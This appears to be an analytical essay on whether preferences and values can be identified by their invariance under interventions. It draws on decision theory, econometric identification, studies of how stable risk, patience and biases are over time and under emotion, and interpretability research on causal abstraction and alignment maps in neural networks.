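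Now suppose a second medicine prevents all reactions. A reaction is then no longer a direct effect of the antibiotic or the risk factor, so their terms need revision. The terms for welfare, relief and length of stay don't change. In Vassend's example, the antibiotic now adds 2 for a patient who gets relief, making the total 112. We can tell from the condition which term to reconsider, but not the new number, so someone has to ask for it again.

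Similarly, if people discover an effect they had overlooked, they have to revise only the terms for its direct causes and add a term for the effect itself. Vassend's condition requires the model to include every effect that two of its variables share. For example, someone might think that the value of drinking orange juice has nothing to do with their antibiotic, then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. The model can leave out effects that only one variable has, such as the antibiotic's price, which then becomes part of the antibiotic's own term. A nonzero term is therefore weak evidence that someone values a thing for itself, much as a response to pay was weak evidence when the model left out admiration.

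Vassend's account is the most precise one here of how new information should change instrumental values, but it can't identify which values a person has. It concerns the utility of events in the world, such as recovery and adverse reactions, and a patient's evaluations could satisfy it even if no part of their brain corresponded to any of its terms. Vassend also offers it as a normative constraint, and people can violate it. A patient might still dread the antibiotic because of the risk factor after learning that no reaction will occur, even though this preference is unreasonable by Vassend's standard.

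Vassend's argument for the condition also assumes something close to what the invariance criterion is meant to establish. One premise is that an intervention leaves the utility function unchanged for any part of the causal model that it does not alter. Vassend defends this premise as a reasonable requirement, not as a finding about people. He also leaves out some of the information most likely to change final values. How bad someone thinks lying is may depend on whether they accept utilitarianism, the view that only total well-being matters, but the truth of a moral theory isn't an event with causes and effects, so his diagrams can't include it. A reader who gives up meat after reading a philosophical argument has received new information, but the condition doesn't cover whether or how her values should change.

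### What restores identification in dynamic choice models

Economists face a similar problem when they study decisions whose consequences arrive later. They describe these decisions with *dynamic discrete choice models*, in which a person repeatedly picks one of a few options. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that a wrong discount factor can fit the same choices if the economist adjusts the utilities.

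Take a student who decides each evening whether to study for an exam that will be worth 10 to her next year. The net value of studying is

δ × 10 − effort

where δ is her discount factor and the last term is how unpleasant she finds the work. If the economist assumes how random influences affect her choices, the share of evenings on which she studies reveals the net value. Suppose it is 2. She may be patient and find the work hard, with δ = 0.9 and an effort of 7. She may equally be impatient and find it easier, with δ = 0.5 and an effort of 3.

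To separate these possibilities, the economist can look for something that changes the future reward but not the effort that studying takes today. Suppose employers announce that the qualification will be worth 15 next year instead of 10. The net value of studying rises by 5δ, which is 4.5 for the patient student and 2.5 for the impatient one. This works only if the announcement doesn't make studying more or less pleasant today, an assumption called an exclusion restriction.

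*Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) analyses restrictions of this kind. An earlier version observed that other economists had either assumed that they knew the discount factor or used restrictions that were hard to interpret and to satisfy in practice. Abbring and Daljord instead restrict the utilities directly, which produces an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation may have several solutions, contrary to a common intuition.

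A grant with a delayed cost shows how this can happen. Suppose students who pass will receive a grant worth 10 next year and have to repay it, at a cost of 10, the year after. This raises the net value of studying by

10δ − 10δ²

If the economist observes a rise of 2.4, the discount factor could be 0.4 or 0.6. An impatient student cares little about the grant, while a more patient one cares about it but also minds the repayment, and both happen to be equally keen.

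The same example shows how choices can contradict an exclusion restriction. The expression 10δ − 10δ² is never larger than 2.5, so no discount factor would fit if the economist observed a rise of 4. Such a rise would mean that either the grant also made studying more pleasant, perhaps by making the student feel appreciated, or some other assumption was wrong. Abbring and Daljord show more generally that these restrictions rule out some patterns of choice that the model would otherwise allow, so economists can partly test them.

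### Testing whether news leaves values alone

The claim that information changes beliefs but not values is an exclusion restriction of the same kind. If a bad audit lowers the most the donor will pay from 5 to 4, and changes only the believed benefit q, then q must have fallen by a fifth. We can therefore infer the proportional change in q, but not its level.

The observer can find the level by measuring the belief in a setting where the goal is obvious, as researchers did with tennis servers who wanted to win. For example, the observer could offer the donor a prize for correctly predicting how much good the wells will do. Suppose the donor predicts 5 before the audit and 4 after it. If the audit changed only this belief, the highest acceptable cost should also fall by a fifth, from 5 to 4. If it falls to 3, something else has changed too.

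A second charity could help identify what caused the extra fall from 4 to 3. Suppose it digs wells for the same people, the donor would also have paid up to 5 for its work before the audit, and the donor's prediction for it hasn't changed. If the audit reduced the donor's concern for these people, the most the donor would give to the second charity should also fall by a quarter, to 3.75. If that amount stays at 5, the extra fall applies only to the first charity, perhaps because the donor resents being misled. Even a fall to 3.75 wouldn't prove that the donor cares less, because lower spirits or a greater dislike of losing money would have the same effect.

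These tests also need exclusion restrictions. The donor has to use the same belief when predicting as when giving, and people may not. Someone might predict cautiously to win the prize but be more hopeful when giving. The observer also has to assume that the prize doesn't change how the donor thinks about the charity. Still, these assumptions are easier to check than the claim that news doesn't change values. For instance, the observer could vary the size of the prize and see whether the predictions change.

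The message about women fetching water is harder. Suppose the donor would have paid 5 for a well that they thought would save a woman two hours a day, and the message convinces them that it will save four. If only the belief changed, and every hour counts equally, the donor should now be willing to pay up to 10. If the donor is willing to pay 15, the message may have increased their concern for the women. But the donor may always have thought that sparing someone four hours of work a day was three times as good as sparing them two. The observer could settle this by asking, before sending the message, how much the donor would pay for a well that saved four hours. If the donor had already answered 15, the message changed only a belief. This works for facts that the observer can describe in advance without revealing that they are true. It would not work if hearing the question made the donor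 care more about the women.

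## What experiments on time and emotion show about human preferences

The simplest temporal intervention is to ask someone the same question on another day. Psychologists and economists have done this with hundreds of thousands of people, at intervals from weeks to many years. Others have changed people's emotional state for a few minutes and looked for changes in their choices. Researchers can't directly observe a component like the donor's w in these studies, and most of the studies report a statistic that measures something slightly different from what the criterion requires.

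### What a retest measures

Retest studies usually report the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. The correlation is high when people keep the same relative positions, even if everyone's answers have changed. Suppose three donors place weights of 1, 2 and 3 on helping. If a recession halves all three weights, the correlation is 1, although no donor has the same weight as before. If the least and most generous donors swap weights instead, the group's average is still 2, but the correlation is −1.

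The criterion requires one person's weight to stay at the same level, which neither a stable ranking of people nor a stable average guarantees. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, note that psychologists tend to prefer the stable ranking as a standard, and cite the argument that it allows for changes caused by economic crises, emotions or stress. That makes sense in personality research, but someone looking for an invariant component would want to detect such changes.

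Noise causes the opposite problem, because answers can change when the person hasn't. People misread questions, guess, or face two options they like almost equally. If these errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × (true variance / (true variance + error variance))

where the true variance comes from lasting differences between people. With a true correlation of 0.9 and as much error as true variance, a study would find a correlation of only 0.45. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences have changed.

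### Risk

In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues published a study in which about 1,500 adults completed 39 measures of risk-taking. They summarised what the measures had in common in a single score, similar to a score for general intelligence. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their two scores correlated at 0.85, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*. Many of the individual tasks in which people made risky choices had lower correlations. Combining 39 measures removes much of the noise, but the score describes how people differ from one another and need not correspond to any one part of a single person's decision process.

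Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. They compared three kinds of measure:

- *propensity*, such as how willing people say they are to take risks
- *frequency*, such as how often people say they drink
- *behaviour*, such as choices between lotteries

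The statistical model separates real change from measurement error using how correlations decline as the interval between tests grows. It estimates each measure's reliability, the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. The average was 0.61 for propensity, 0.60 for frequency and 0.25 for behaviour. So even if nobody's attitude to risk changed, two rounds of a typical lottery task would correlate at only about 0.25. Correlations for all three kinds of measure fell further as the interval grew, though less for behaviour.

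The most reliable answers are not always the best guide to what people want. Answers about how much people smoke had a reliability of 0.91, but Bagaïni and colleagues point out that frequency measures can reflect addiction and opportunity as well as an appetite for risk. For example, someone who has spent ten years trying to quit may report smoking the same number of cigarettes every year.

Self-reported willingness to take risks has a related weakness. Stango and Zinman observe that when people answer a question about taking financial risks, we can't tell how much the answer reflects their beliefs about the risks and how much it reflects their feelings about them. A person may give the same answer for decades because she has always thought the stock market was rigged. Lottery tasks state the odds, which makes beliefs easier to separate from preferences, but their results are much noisier.

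The three kinds of measure also correlate only weakly with one another. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so noise does not seem to explain the weak correlations. This makes it doubtful that "risk preference" is a single component whose stability anyone could test. Stable tendencies may well be specific to an activity, so that someone is cautious with money but reckless on a motorbike for thirty years.

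### Patience

Meier and Sprenger's *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015) studied low-income people who came to a free tax service in Boston in 2007 and 2008. Participants made 22 choices between a smaller payment sooner and $50 later, and one participant in ten received the payment from one of their choices.

The study used both kinds of temporal intervention, varying when the money would arrive and when people answered. About 55% of participants preferred $35 today to $50 in a month. When both payments were six months further away, only about 40% preferred the earlier one. The wait between payments was a month in both cases, so a single discount factor like the donor's δ can't explain the difference. Meier and Sprenger used a model with a second number, β, for *present bias*, the extra weight people put on rewards they can have now. In this model, $50 in τ months is worth β × δ^τ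 × 50 today.

For 2007, the estimated β was 0.712 and the estimated monthly δ was 0.954. With these values, $50 in a month is worth 0.712 × 0.954 × 50 = $33.96 today, slightly less than $35. If both payments are at least six months away, β applies to both and cancels out, which leaves 0.954 × 50 = $47.70 to compare with $35. So the preference reverses while β and δ stay fixed. An observer whose model contained only δ would have concluded that these people's patience was not stable.

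The estimates for the group hardly changed between the two years, but individuals were less stable. Among the 203 people who took part both times and gave orderly answers, 73% of choices were the same in both years. The correlation between years was 0.36 for β and 0.25 for δ. Changes in income, employment and family size, together with people's other characteristics, explained at most about 8% of the changes in these measures. The 203 people were older and earned more than those who did not return, so the results may not apply to everyone who took part.

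Meier and Sprenger then asked how much instability noise alone could produce. In their model, people don't always choose the option they value more. The chance of choosing the later payment is

V_later^(1/ν) / (V_sooner^(1/ν) + V_later^(1/ν))

where the Vs are the values of the two payments and ν is the amount of noise. If ν is 0.175, someone who values the options at $33.96 and $35 chooses the later payment 46% of the time. This person would make a different choice about half the time on a second occasion, without any change in β or δ. With the same ν, simulated people with perfectly stable preferences produced a correlation between choices of 0.45, almost exactly the 0.46 that Meier and Sprenger observed.

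So noise could account for all of the instability, but the simulation doesn't fit people's behaviour within a single session. More than 99% of the simulated people gave disorderly answers, such as refusing $47 now in favour of $50 later and then accepting $44 now. Only 14% of real participants did this. Seeing the choices in a list probably helped them to be consistent. But something such as an unpaid bill or a real change in patience could also have shifted all of a person's answers between one year and the next. Two sessions a year apart aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

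The stability of broad personal values, such as how much people value tradition or helping others, is less in doubt. In 2016, Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley reported that several thousand New Zealanders largely kept their positions relative to one another on such values over three years. But people can keep saying that helping others matters to them while giving much less than before, so these answers may not meet the criterion's requirement that choices depend on a value.

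### Changing how people feel

We learn little about how anger affects preferences by retesting people years later, because nobody made them angry. Experiments on emotion include that intervention, but usually with far fewer people.

In 2006, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein reported an experiment in which 35 male students at Berkeley answered questions about sex on a scale from 0 to 100, either in their ordinary state or while sexually aroused. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, the students gave an average answer of 88 in their ordinary state and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after their date said no, they gave an average answer of 20 in their ordinary state and 45 when aroused.

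These differences are large, but the sample was small and the questions were hypothetical. In 2014, Roland Imhoff and Alexander Schmidt reported that arousal also made both men and women less restrained in their answers about sex, but not about other things. This would be surprising if arousal strengthened every desire.

Many of the questions asked the students to predict their own behaviour, so their answers could change without their values changing. Loewenstein has argued that calm people underestimate how much a strong feeling will affect them. A calm student who answers 20 may be wrong about what he would do, and the aroused student may be predicting it more accurately. In that case, the intervention changed his belief about his own conduct, but not necessarily whether he would approve of it.

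Jennifer Lerner, Deborah Small and Loewenstein (2004) tested whether an emotion affects an unrelated decision. About 200 people watched a film clip that was sad, disgusting or neutral. Some then received a set of highlighter pens and named prices for selling it, while others chose between the pens and various amounts of money. After the neutral clip, sellers valued the pens more highly than choosers did, as in the earlier experiment with coffee mugs. Disgust lowered both valuations, and the gap disappeared. Sadness lowered the sellers' valuation and raised the choosers', so choosers valued the pens more highly than sellers did.

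Economists usually explain the ordinary gap by loss aversion, since the sellers have something to lose. If that is right, a few minutes of film removed or reversed the effect of loss aversion (λ). But each of the six groups had only about 33 people, and the result could have other causes. Disgusted people may want to get rid of whatever they have, and sad people may want a change of any sort, without any change in their attitude to losses.

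Research on disgust and morality is a reason for caution about experiments of this size. Several small studies had reported that disgusting smells or tastes made people judge wrongdoing more harshly. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they allowed for journals' preference for positive results. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated one of the best-known experiments, in which people drank something bitter, with 1,137 participants in 11 laboratories and found little or no effect. Moral judgments therefore seem fairly resistant to disgust unrelated to the case, although this doesn't show that they would resist anger at the person on trial.

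Fear may have a stronger effect, at least on people with frightening memories. In a study in Afghanistan published in 2014, Michael Callen and colleagues measured how much extra people value an outcome because it is certain. They found what chance of getting 450 afghanis each person considered as good as 150 for certain, and what chance they considered as good as an even gamble between 150 and 450.

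Suppose someone values a certain 150 as much as a 65% chance of 450, and values a gamble with equal chances of 150 and 450 as much as a 75% chance of 450. The second answer implies that the 150 in the gamble is worth a 50% chance of 450, because half of 50% plus half of 100% is 75%. The 150 was therefore worth 15 percentage points more when it was certain, and this difference is the *certainty premium*. Callen and colleagues asked some participants to recall a frightening experience before answering, which raised the premium among those who had been exposed to violence.

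Stango and Zinman used the same questions in the United States, with dollars, and found an average premium of 16 points, compared with 37 in Afghanistan. When they measured it again three years later, the correlation between the two rounds for having a positive premium was 0.18, or 0.83 after a correction for noise. If both sets of results are right, people's ranking by premium can stay nearly the same for years even though recalling a frightening event changes the premium within minutes, so even large retests over years can't substitute for experiments on emotion.

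Bodily states can affect plans as well as immediate choices, so asking people to plan ahead doesn't guarantee an answer free of their present state. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who had just had lunch. When the snacks arrived a week later, the employees could choose again, and many who had planned to eat fruit took something less healthy.

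### Whether biases stay fixed too

Stango and Zinman's results suggest that people's biases are about as stable as their preferences, which would make it harder to use stability to identify values. They measured 25 biases in 845 American adults in 2014 and again in 2017, and the average correlation between the two rounds was 0.33. For comparable measures of ordinary preferences in the same people, the correlations were 0.29 for patience and 0.38 for willingness to gamble with lifetime income.

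The table gives their results for five biases. The "expected by chance" column gives the share of people who would have been classified the same way in both rounds if their 2014 and 2017 answers had been unrelated.

| Bias | Share with the bias, 2014 and 2017 | Same classification | Expected by chance | Correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 64%, 60% | 69% | 53% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
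| Dislike of unknown odds | 74%, 76% | 72% | 62% | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Underestimating the growth of savings | 44%, 41% | 78% | 51% | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Present bias, snacks | 14%, 17% | 77% | 74% | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Present bias, money | 26%, 25% | 64% | 62% | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Loss aversion looks fairly stable, but present bias for money hardly looks stable at all, even though the share of people who show it barely changed. For present bias, 64% of people kept the same classification, only two percentage points more than chance would produce. Meier and Sprenger found a much higher correlation for β, 0.36, but they used a different task over a shorter interval. Another study, which Stango and Zinman cite, used a task like their own and found a correlation of 0.03 after about 16 months, so the choice of task may matter more than the time between tests.

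To correct for noise, Stango and Zinman predict each person's loss aversion in one round from that person's other biases in the same round, then compare the prediction with the loss aversion they measured in the other round. They use other biases because someone who misreads a question about lotteries won't necessarily make a mistake on a question about snacks. The method requires errors to be independent between questions and between rounds, which is another exclusion restriction. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but a corrected figure slightly above 1 is within the method's margin of error.

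The correction may also overstate how stable loss aversion is, because it relies on the part of loss aversion that correlates with other biases, and this part could be more stable than the rest. Stango and Zinman think their method is unlikely to mistake real change for noise, and their statistical tests of its assumptions are mostly reassuring. But the other biases predict present bias for money so poorly that its corrected figure is not very informative.

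Even 0.88 describes how people rank relative to one another, not the level of λ, which is what the criterion needs. The loss aversion test had two questions. One offered an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, and the other offered six plays of the same gamble. A person refuses a single play if λ × 0.5 × 50 is more than 0.5 × 80, that is, if λ is above 1.6. For six plays taken together, the average gain is four times the average loss, so the person refuses only if λ is above 4. A donor whose λ rose from 2 to 3.5 would therefore refuse the single play and accept the six plays in both years. Stango and Zinman also acknowledge that people might refuse these gambles because they dislike any small risk, whether or not they are loss averse.

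Intelligence, personality, demographics, patience and risk aversion together explained only about 6% of the differences in people's average bias, after an adjustment for the number of variables. The stability of biases is therefore probably not a by-product of stable intelligence or personality. People with steadier finances, households or life satisfaction also didn't have steadier biases. This is some evidence that ordinary changes of circumstance don't affect biases much, but life satisfaction reported in two surveys is a poor measure of someone's mood on the day.

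### Stable mistakes and changing values

People's tendency to underestimate how savings grow is the clearest case of a stable mistake. Stango and Zinman asked how much $200 would be worth after two years at 10% interest. The answer is $242, and many people give a lower one. They repeat this error at least as consistently as they refuse the gambles, and it can affect how much they save. An observer who identified values only by whether they stay fixed over three years would have to count this error as a value.

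Adding informational interventions deals with this case, because someone can explain compound interest and show the person the right answer. Loss aversion is harder to deal with, because a person can fully understand the odds, refuse the gamble, and still refuse after hearing that economists consider the refusal a bias.

The baseline donor has a λ of 2 and gives only if D is positive. The table compares this donor's D with its value if an adviser treated the extra weight on losses as a bias and set λ to 1.

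| Situation | D if λ = 2 | D if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 5 |
| Worse news | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Longer delay | −0.71 | 3.29 |
| Anger | −3.5 | 0.5 |

When λ is set to 1, all three refusals become donations. The donor's beliefs, patience and mood are the same in both columns, as is the evidence about how stable λ is. The advice differs only because one adviser calls loss aversion a value and the other calls it a bias.

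An adviser could also treat half of the extra weight as a mistake, which would make λ 1.5. The donor should then give after the bad news (D = 1.2) and the longer delay (D = 1.29), but not when angry (D = −1.5). No retest could show which of the three values of λ is right.

The experiment with sad films suggests a possible solution, since λ would no longer count as a value if sadness really changes it. But as with the coffee mugs, the inconsistency alone wouldn't show which weight on losses is the mistake. The same experiment might also rule out w as a value, since sad people seemed to want the pens more, and sadness could likewise change how much a donor wants to help.

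Defining values by invariance can also exclude things people value. Someone who has lived through bombings may prefer a small, certain income to a larger, uncertain one, especially when she remembers the bombings. Her memories may distort her judgment, or they may remind her of what it is like to lose everything. Her certainty premium would rise by the same amount in either case, and she would probably object if an adviser discounted her preference because it was strongest when she was afraid.

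The Berkeley students' answers contain both kinds of change. Arousal made them rate various sexual activities as more appealing and made them more willing to ignore a refusal. Most people would accept that a man wants intimacy even if he wants it only when aroused. They would judge his willingness to ignore a refusal very differently, and he probably would too when calm. A definition that requires values to stay fixed under arousal would exclude both the desire for intimacy and the willingness to ignore a refusal.

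## Whether a brain or network has one correct high-level description

The criterion applies to components such as w, the donor's weight on helping, but a brain consists of unlabelled neurons. To check whether w stays fixed, we first have to decide which brain activity counts as w and which counts as the belief q. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists who could record every neuron and set it to any level, and ask how much of the work of explaining thought would remain. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial neural networks, so we can see how much it helps them explain what those networks do.

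A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, its *activation*, from the activations in the previous layer. A *causal abstraction* of the network is a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the network's outputs, including after someone intervenes on the network.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. A participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two matched pairs get a "yes", and so do two mismatched pairs. One matched and one mismatched pair get a "no". A simple model of how to solve this has two inner variables:

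- B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't
- B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches and 0 if it doesn't
- the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂

Here is a simplified version of a network they built by hand for the task. Each picture is a 0 or a 1, written x₁ to x₄, and four units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄. No unit in it is B₁. But h₁ and h₂ are both 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it doesn't, so perhaps the two units together carry B₁. An *interchange intervention* tests this:

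1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 1, 0). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0). Now only the second pair matches, and the output is again "no". Record h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values. The four activations are now 1, 0, 1 and 0. Since 1 + 0 = 1 + 0, the output is "yes".
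4. Make the same swap in the simple model. B₁ from the source is 0 and B₂ from the base is 0, so the model also gives "yes".

The agreement is informative because neither input produces a "yes" by itself. If someone had wrongly guessed that h₁ and h₃ carried B₁ and copied those instead, the activations would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the network would have output "no", which doesn't match the model. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the model agree, a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

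A similar test for the donor would use the fundraising film that raises w from 2 to 3. An experimenter would record the activity that supposedly carries w after the film and write it into the donor's brain on an ordinary day. If the activity does carry w, the highest cost the donor accepts should rise from 5 × 0.9^t to 7.5 × 0.9^t, and the donor's beliefs about the charity should not change.

### How the description affects what stays fixed

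In networks that learn from data, groups of units seldom match variables so neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for the picture task found no group of units that carried B₁ or B₂. The researchers found the variables only after rotating the axes, that is, describing each layer by weighted sums of its units instead of by individual units.

Such a translation is an *alignment map*. It turns the activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variables of the simple model. It has to be reversible so that an experimenter can change one number and translate the list back into activations. Researchers usually find the map by *distributed alignment search*, in which a computer adjusts the map until interchange interventions give the outputs that the simple model predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the search as locating an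 abstract variable in a few directions in the space of activations.

A reversible map keeps all the information in the network, but it can change which components stay fixed. Suppose two units have activations a = 3 and b = 2, and a piece of news changes them to 4 and 1. Neither activation stays fixed, but their sum is still 5. If we instead describe the network by a and the sum s = a + b, one component changes and the other stays fixed. This description contains the same information, since b = s − a.

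A map can also remove a fixed component. If other news moves the units from (3, 2) to (3, 4), the first unit, a, stays at 3. But the sum of the two units goes from 5 to 7 and their difference goes from 1 to −1, so neither stays fixed if the map describes the units by their sum and difference.

The invariance criterion also requires choices to depend on the component, but this doesn't exclude a + b. Suppose the network's choices depend only on a, and b has no effect on anything. If an experimenter raises the sum from 5 to 7 and holds the difference at 1, the units move from (3, 2) to (4, 3), and the choice may change because a has risen. The sum therefore passes both conditions, even though the news changed a, the only unit that affects choices. If the experimenter had held a at 3 instead, b would have risen to 4 and the choice would have stayed the same. So whether choices depend on a component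 can vary with the other components in the description.

This problem grows with the size of the network. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and an observer records how each of 50 interventions shifts its activations from the same starting point. A weighted sum of the units stays fixed if its weights satisfy one equation for each shift. With 50 equations and 1,000 weights to choose, at least 950 independent weighted sums stay fixed. If the network's decision depends on a weighted sum of the units, at least one of the fixed sums will almost always affect it too, so an observer who looks for "values" in this way is nearly certain to find some.

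Finding a fixed component shows very little if someone used only a handful of interventions and could choose the weights freely. More interventions make such a component harder to find. After 1,000 independent shifts, no weighted sum has to stay fixed, so one that still did would be a real discovery.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Weighted sums are among the simplest alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

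- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, if we ignore rounding errors.

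The proof is easiest to see for a single layer. No two inputs produce the same state, so each state serves as an ID number for its input. The map uses this number to look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, then puts the value in one slot and the number in the others. An interchange intervention combines one input's value with another input's number. If that combination never occurs in an ordinary run, the map can translate it back into any unused state. There are always enough unused states from which the network happens to give the answer that the algorithm predicts, so the map can use one of those.

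The map therefore contains a list of correct answers, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function R_π. With unrestricted maps, an observer can align the same brain with either a list or a calculation, so looking inside the donor's brain doesn't rule out such a list, though it was supposed to.

Even a very simple map can reverse the donor's values. Flipping the sign of the activation that carries concern for villagers, then flipping it back at the step that selects the action, does not change the result of any interchange intervention.

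The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one on a version of the picture task in which each picture is a list of four numbers. Their trained network had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. They tried to align it with three algorithms. One computes whether each pair matches, one computes this only for the first pair, and one just keeps a copy of the first picture.

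With linear maps, which are limited to weighted sums, the scores for the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, but they were close to perfect in every layer with a flexible non-linear map, itself a small neural network. On an untrained network with random connections, the flexible map also scored over 80% for the algorithm that checks both pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

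The third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was too small. When they trained it on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but when they trained it on 1,280,000, it never got above 55%, even on its training examples.

They then turned to language models. In the task, a short text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model should continue with "Juana". They tested an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. They used models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Only the two largest learned the task.

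Non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100% on models of every size before any training. Networks with random connections therefore appeared to implement an algorithm for identifying the recipient, even though they couldn't do the task. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

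### Limits on the map

All these scores came from sentences that the computer had not used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised sentences. But the names in them were familiar. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names as well, the results for the largest model were quite different:

| Network and map | New sentences, familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, non-linear map | perfect | failed |
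| Trained, non-linear map | perfect or nearly so | perfect |
| Trained, linear map | nearly perfect | fairly high |

The map for the untrained network probably relied on the particular names, while the maps for the trained network captured something that applied to names in general. So a demanding enough test can distinguish a network that does the task from one that doesn't, even when the map is very flexible.

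It is harder to tell which of two algorithms a competent network uses. Sutter and colleagues studied a logical task that can be solved by computing either "(p and q) or (q and r)" or "q and (p or r)", which always have the same truth value. They trained one network to use the first solution and another to use the second. With linear maps, the solution each network had learned scored almost perfectly, while the other solution scored only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both solutions scored almost perfectly in both networks.

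For the donor, this is like the difference between having one concern and having two. A donor who gives to two charities might multiply a single weight by the total benefit, w × (q₁ + q₂), or might keep a separate copy of the weight for each charity and calculate w × q₁ + w × q₂. Both calculations give the same choice for every offer, but the difference matters if a film about one charity could raise one copy and leave the other unchanged. Behaviour before the film can't show which calculation the donor uses. The experiment suggests that access to the internal process sometimes could, provided that we have reason to limit the map.

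The usual argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read a weighted sum, so information in that form is available for use. Geiger and colleagues find this plausible as a rule of thumb. But some networks store information in other ways, such as the small networks they mention that are trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These record a symbol's position in the magnitude of an activation pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. A linear search would miss this. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without assuming linearity, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity in a map a higher score justifies.

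Linear maps can also find structure that a network doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that correctly writes "the man is" and "the men are". They imagine adding a unit with no outgoing connections that records whether the subject is male or female, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But a linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether the verb is plural.

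For example, the gender unit might be −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the number direction −1 for a singular subject and positive for a plural one. Their sum is then −4 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". If we copy the woman's sum into the man's sentence and hold the gender unit minus the number direction at −2, the gender unit becomes 0 and the number direction becomes 2, so the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it for that. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They report finding such features in real language models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

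A search for the donor's values could go wrong in the same way. Some of the donor's brain activity may only register that an appeal is about poor villagers, while other activity pushes the donor towards giving. A map that combined the two and labelled them "concern for villagers" would pass the interchange test, even if the registering activity never normally influenced the activity that pushes towards giving.

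*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several alignment maps may connect the same network to the same simple model. Two observers could therefore agree that the donor's brain contains a weight on helping but locate it in different patterns of activity, and the two patterns may respond differently to anger.

### Prediction as a test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and most of what follows from it. If a map gives an experimenter perfect control over a network in the terms of some algorithm, they accept that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the map is. But they deny that every such claim explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested situations.

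For example, a child who has done the picture task with shapes and faces might next see arrows that point up or down. If the child really checks each pair and then compares the results, we should expect success as soon as the child can tell up from down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. In work by Jing Huang and colleagues on language models, finding a variable with a linear map helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

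Geiger and colleagues also find it reassuring that the contrived maps were hard to find, and write that even flexible networks could not learn them. This is consistent with the results for the algorithm that copies the first picture, but in the other cases Sutter and colleagues learned accurate maps for untrained networks. The argument therefore has to rest on prediction.

This test is much more neutral than asking an observer which components look like values. Two people who disagree about charity can each fix a map today, predict next month's choices and see who is right. The names experiment shows that a map can fail the test. But someone still has to decide which new situations count, since the untrained network passed with new sentences and failed with new names. Choosing test cases therefore raises the same problem as choosing the intervention set. A map that locates a fixed concern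 for villagers may pass when tested with audits and fail when tested with fundraising films.

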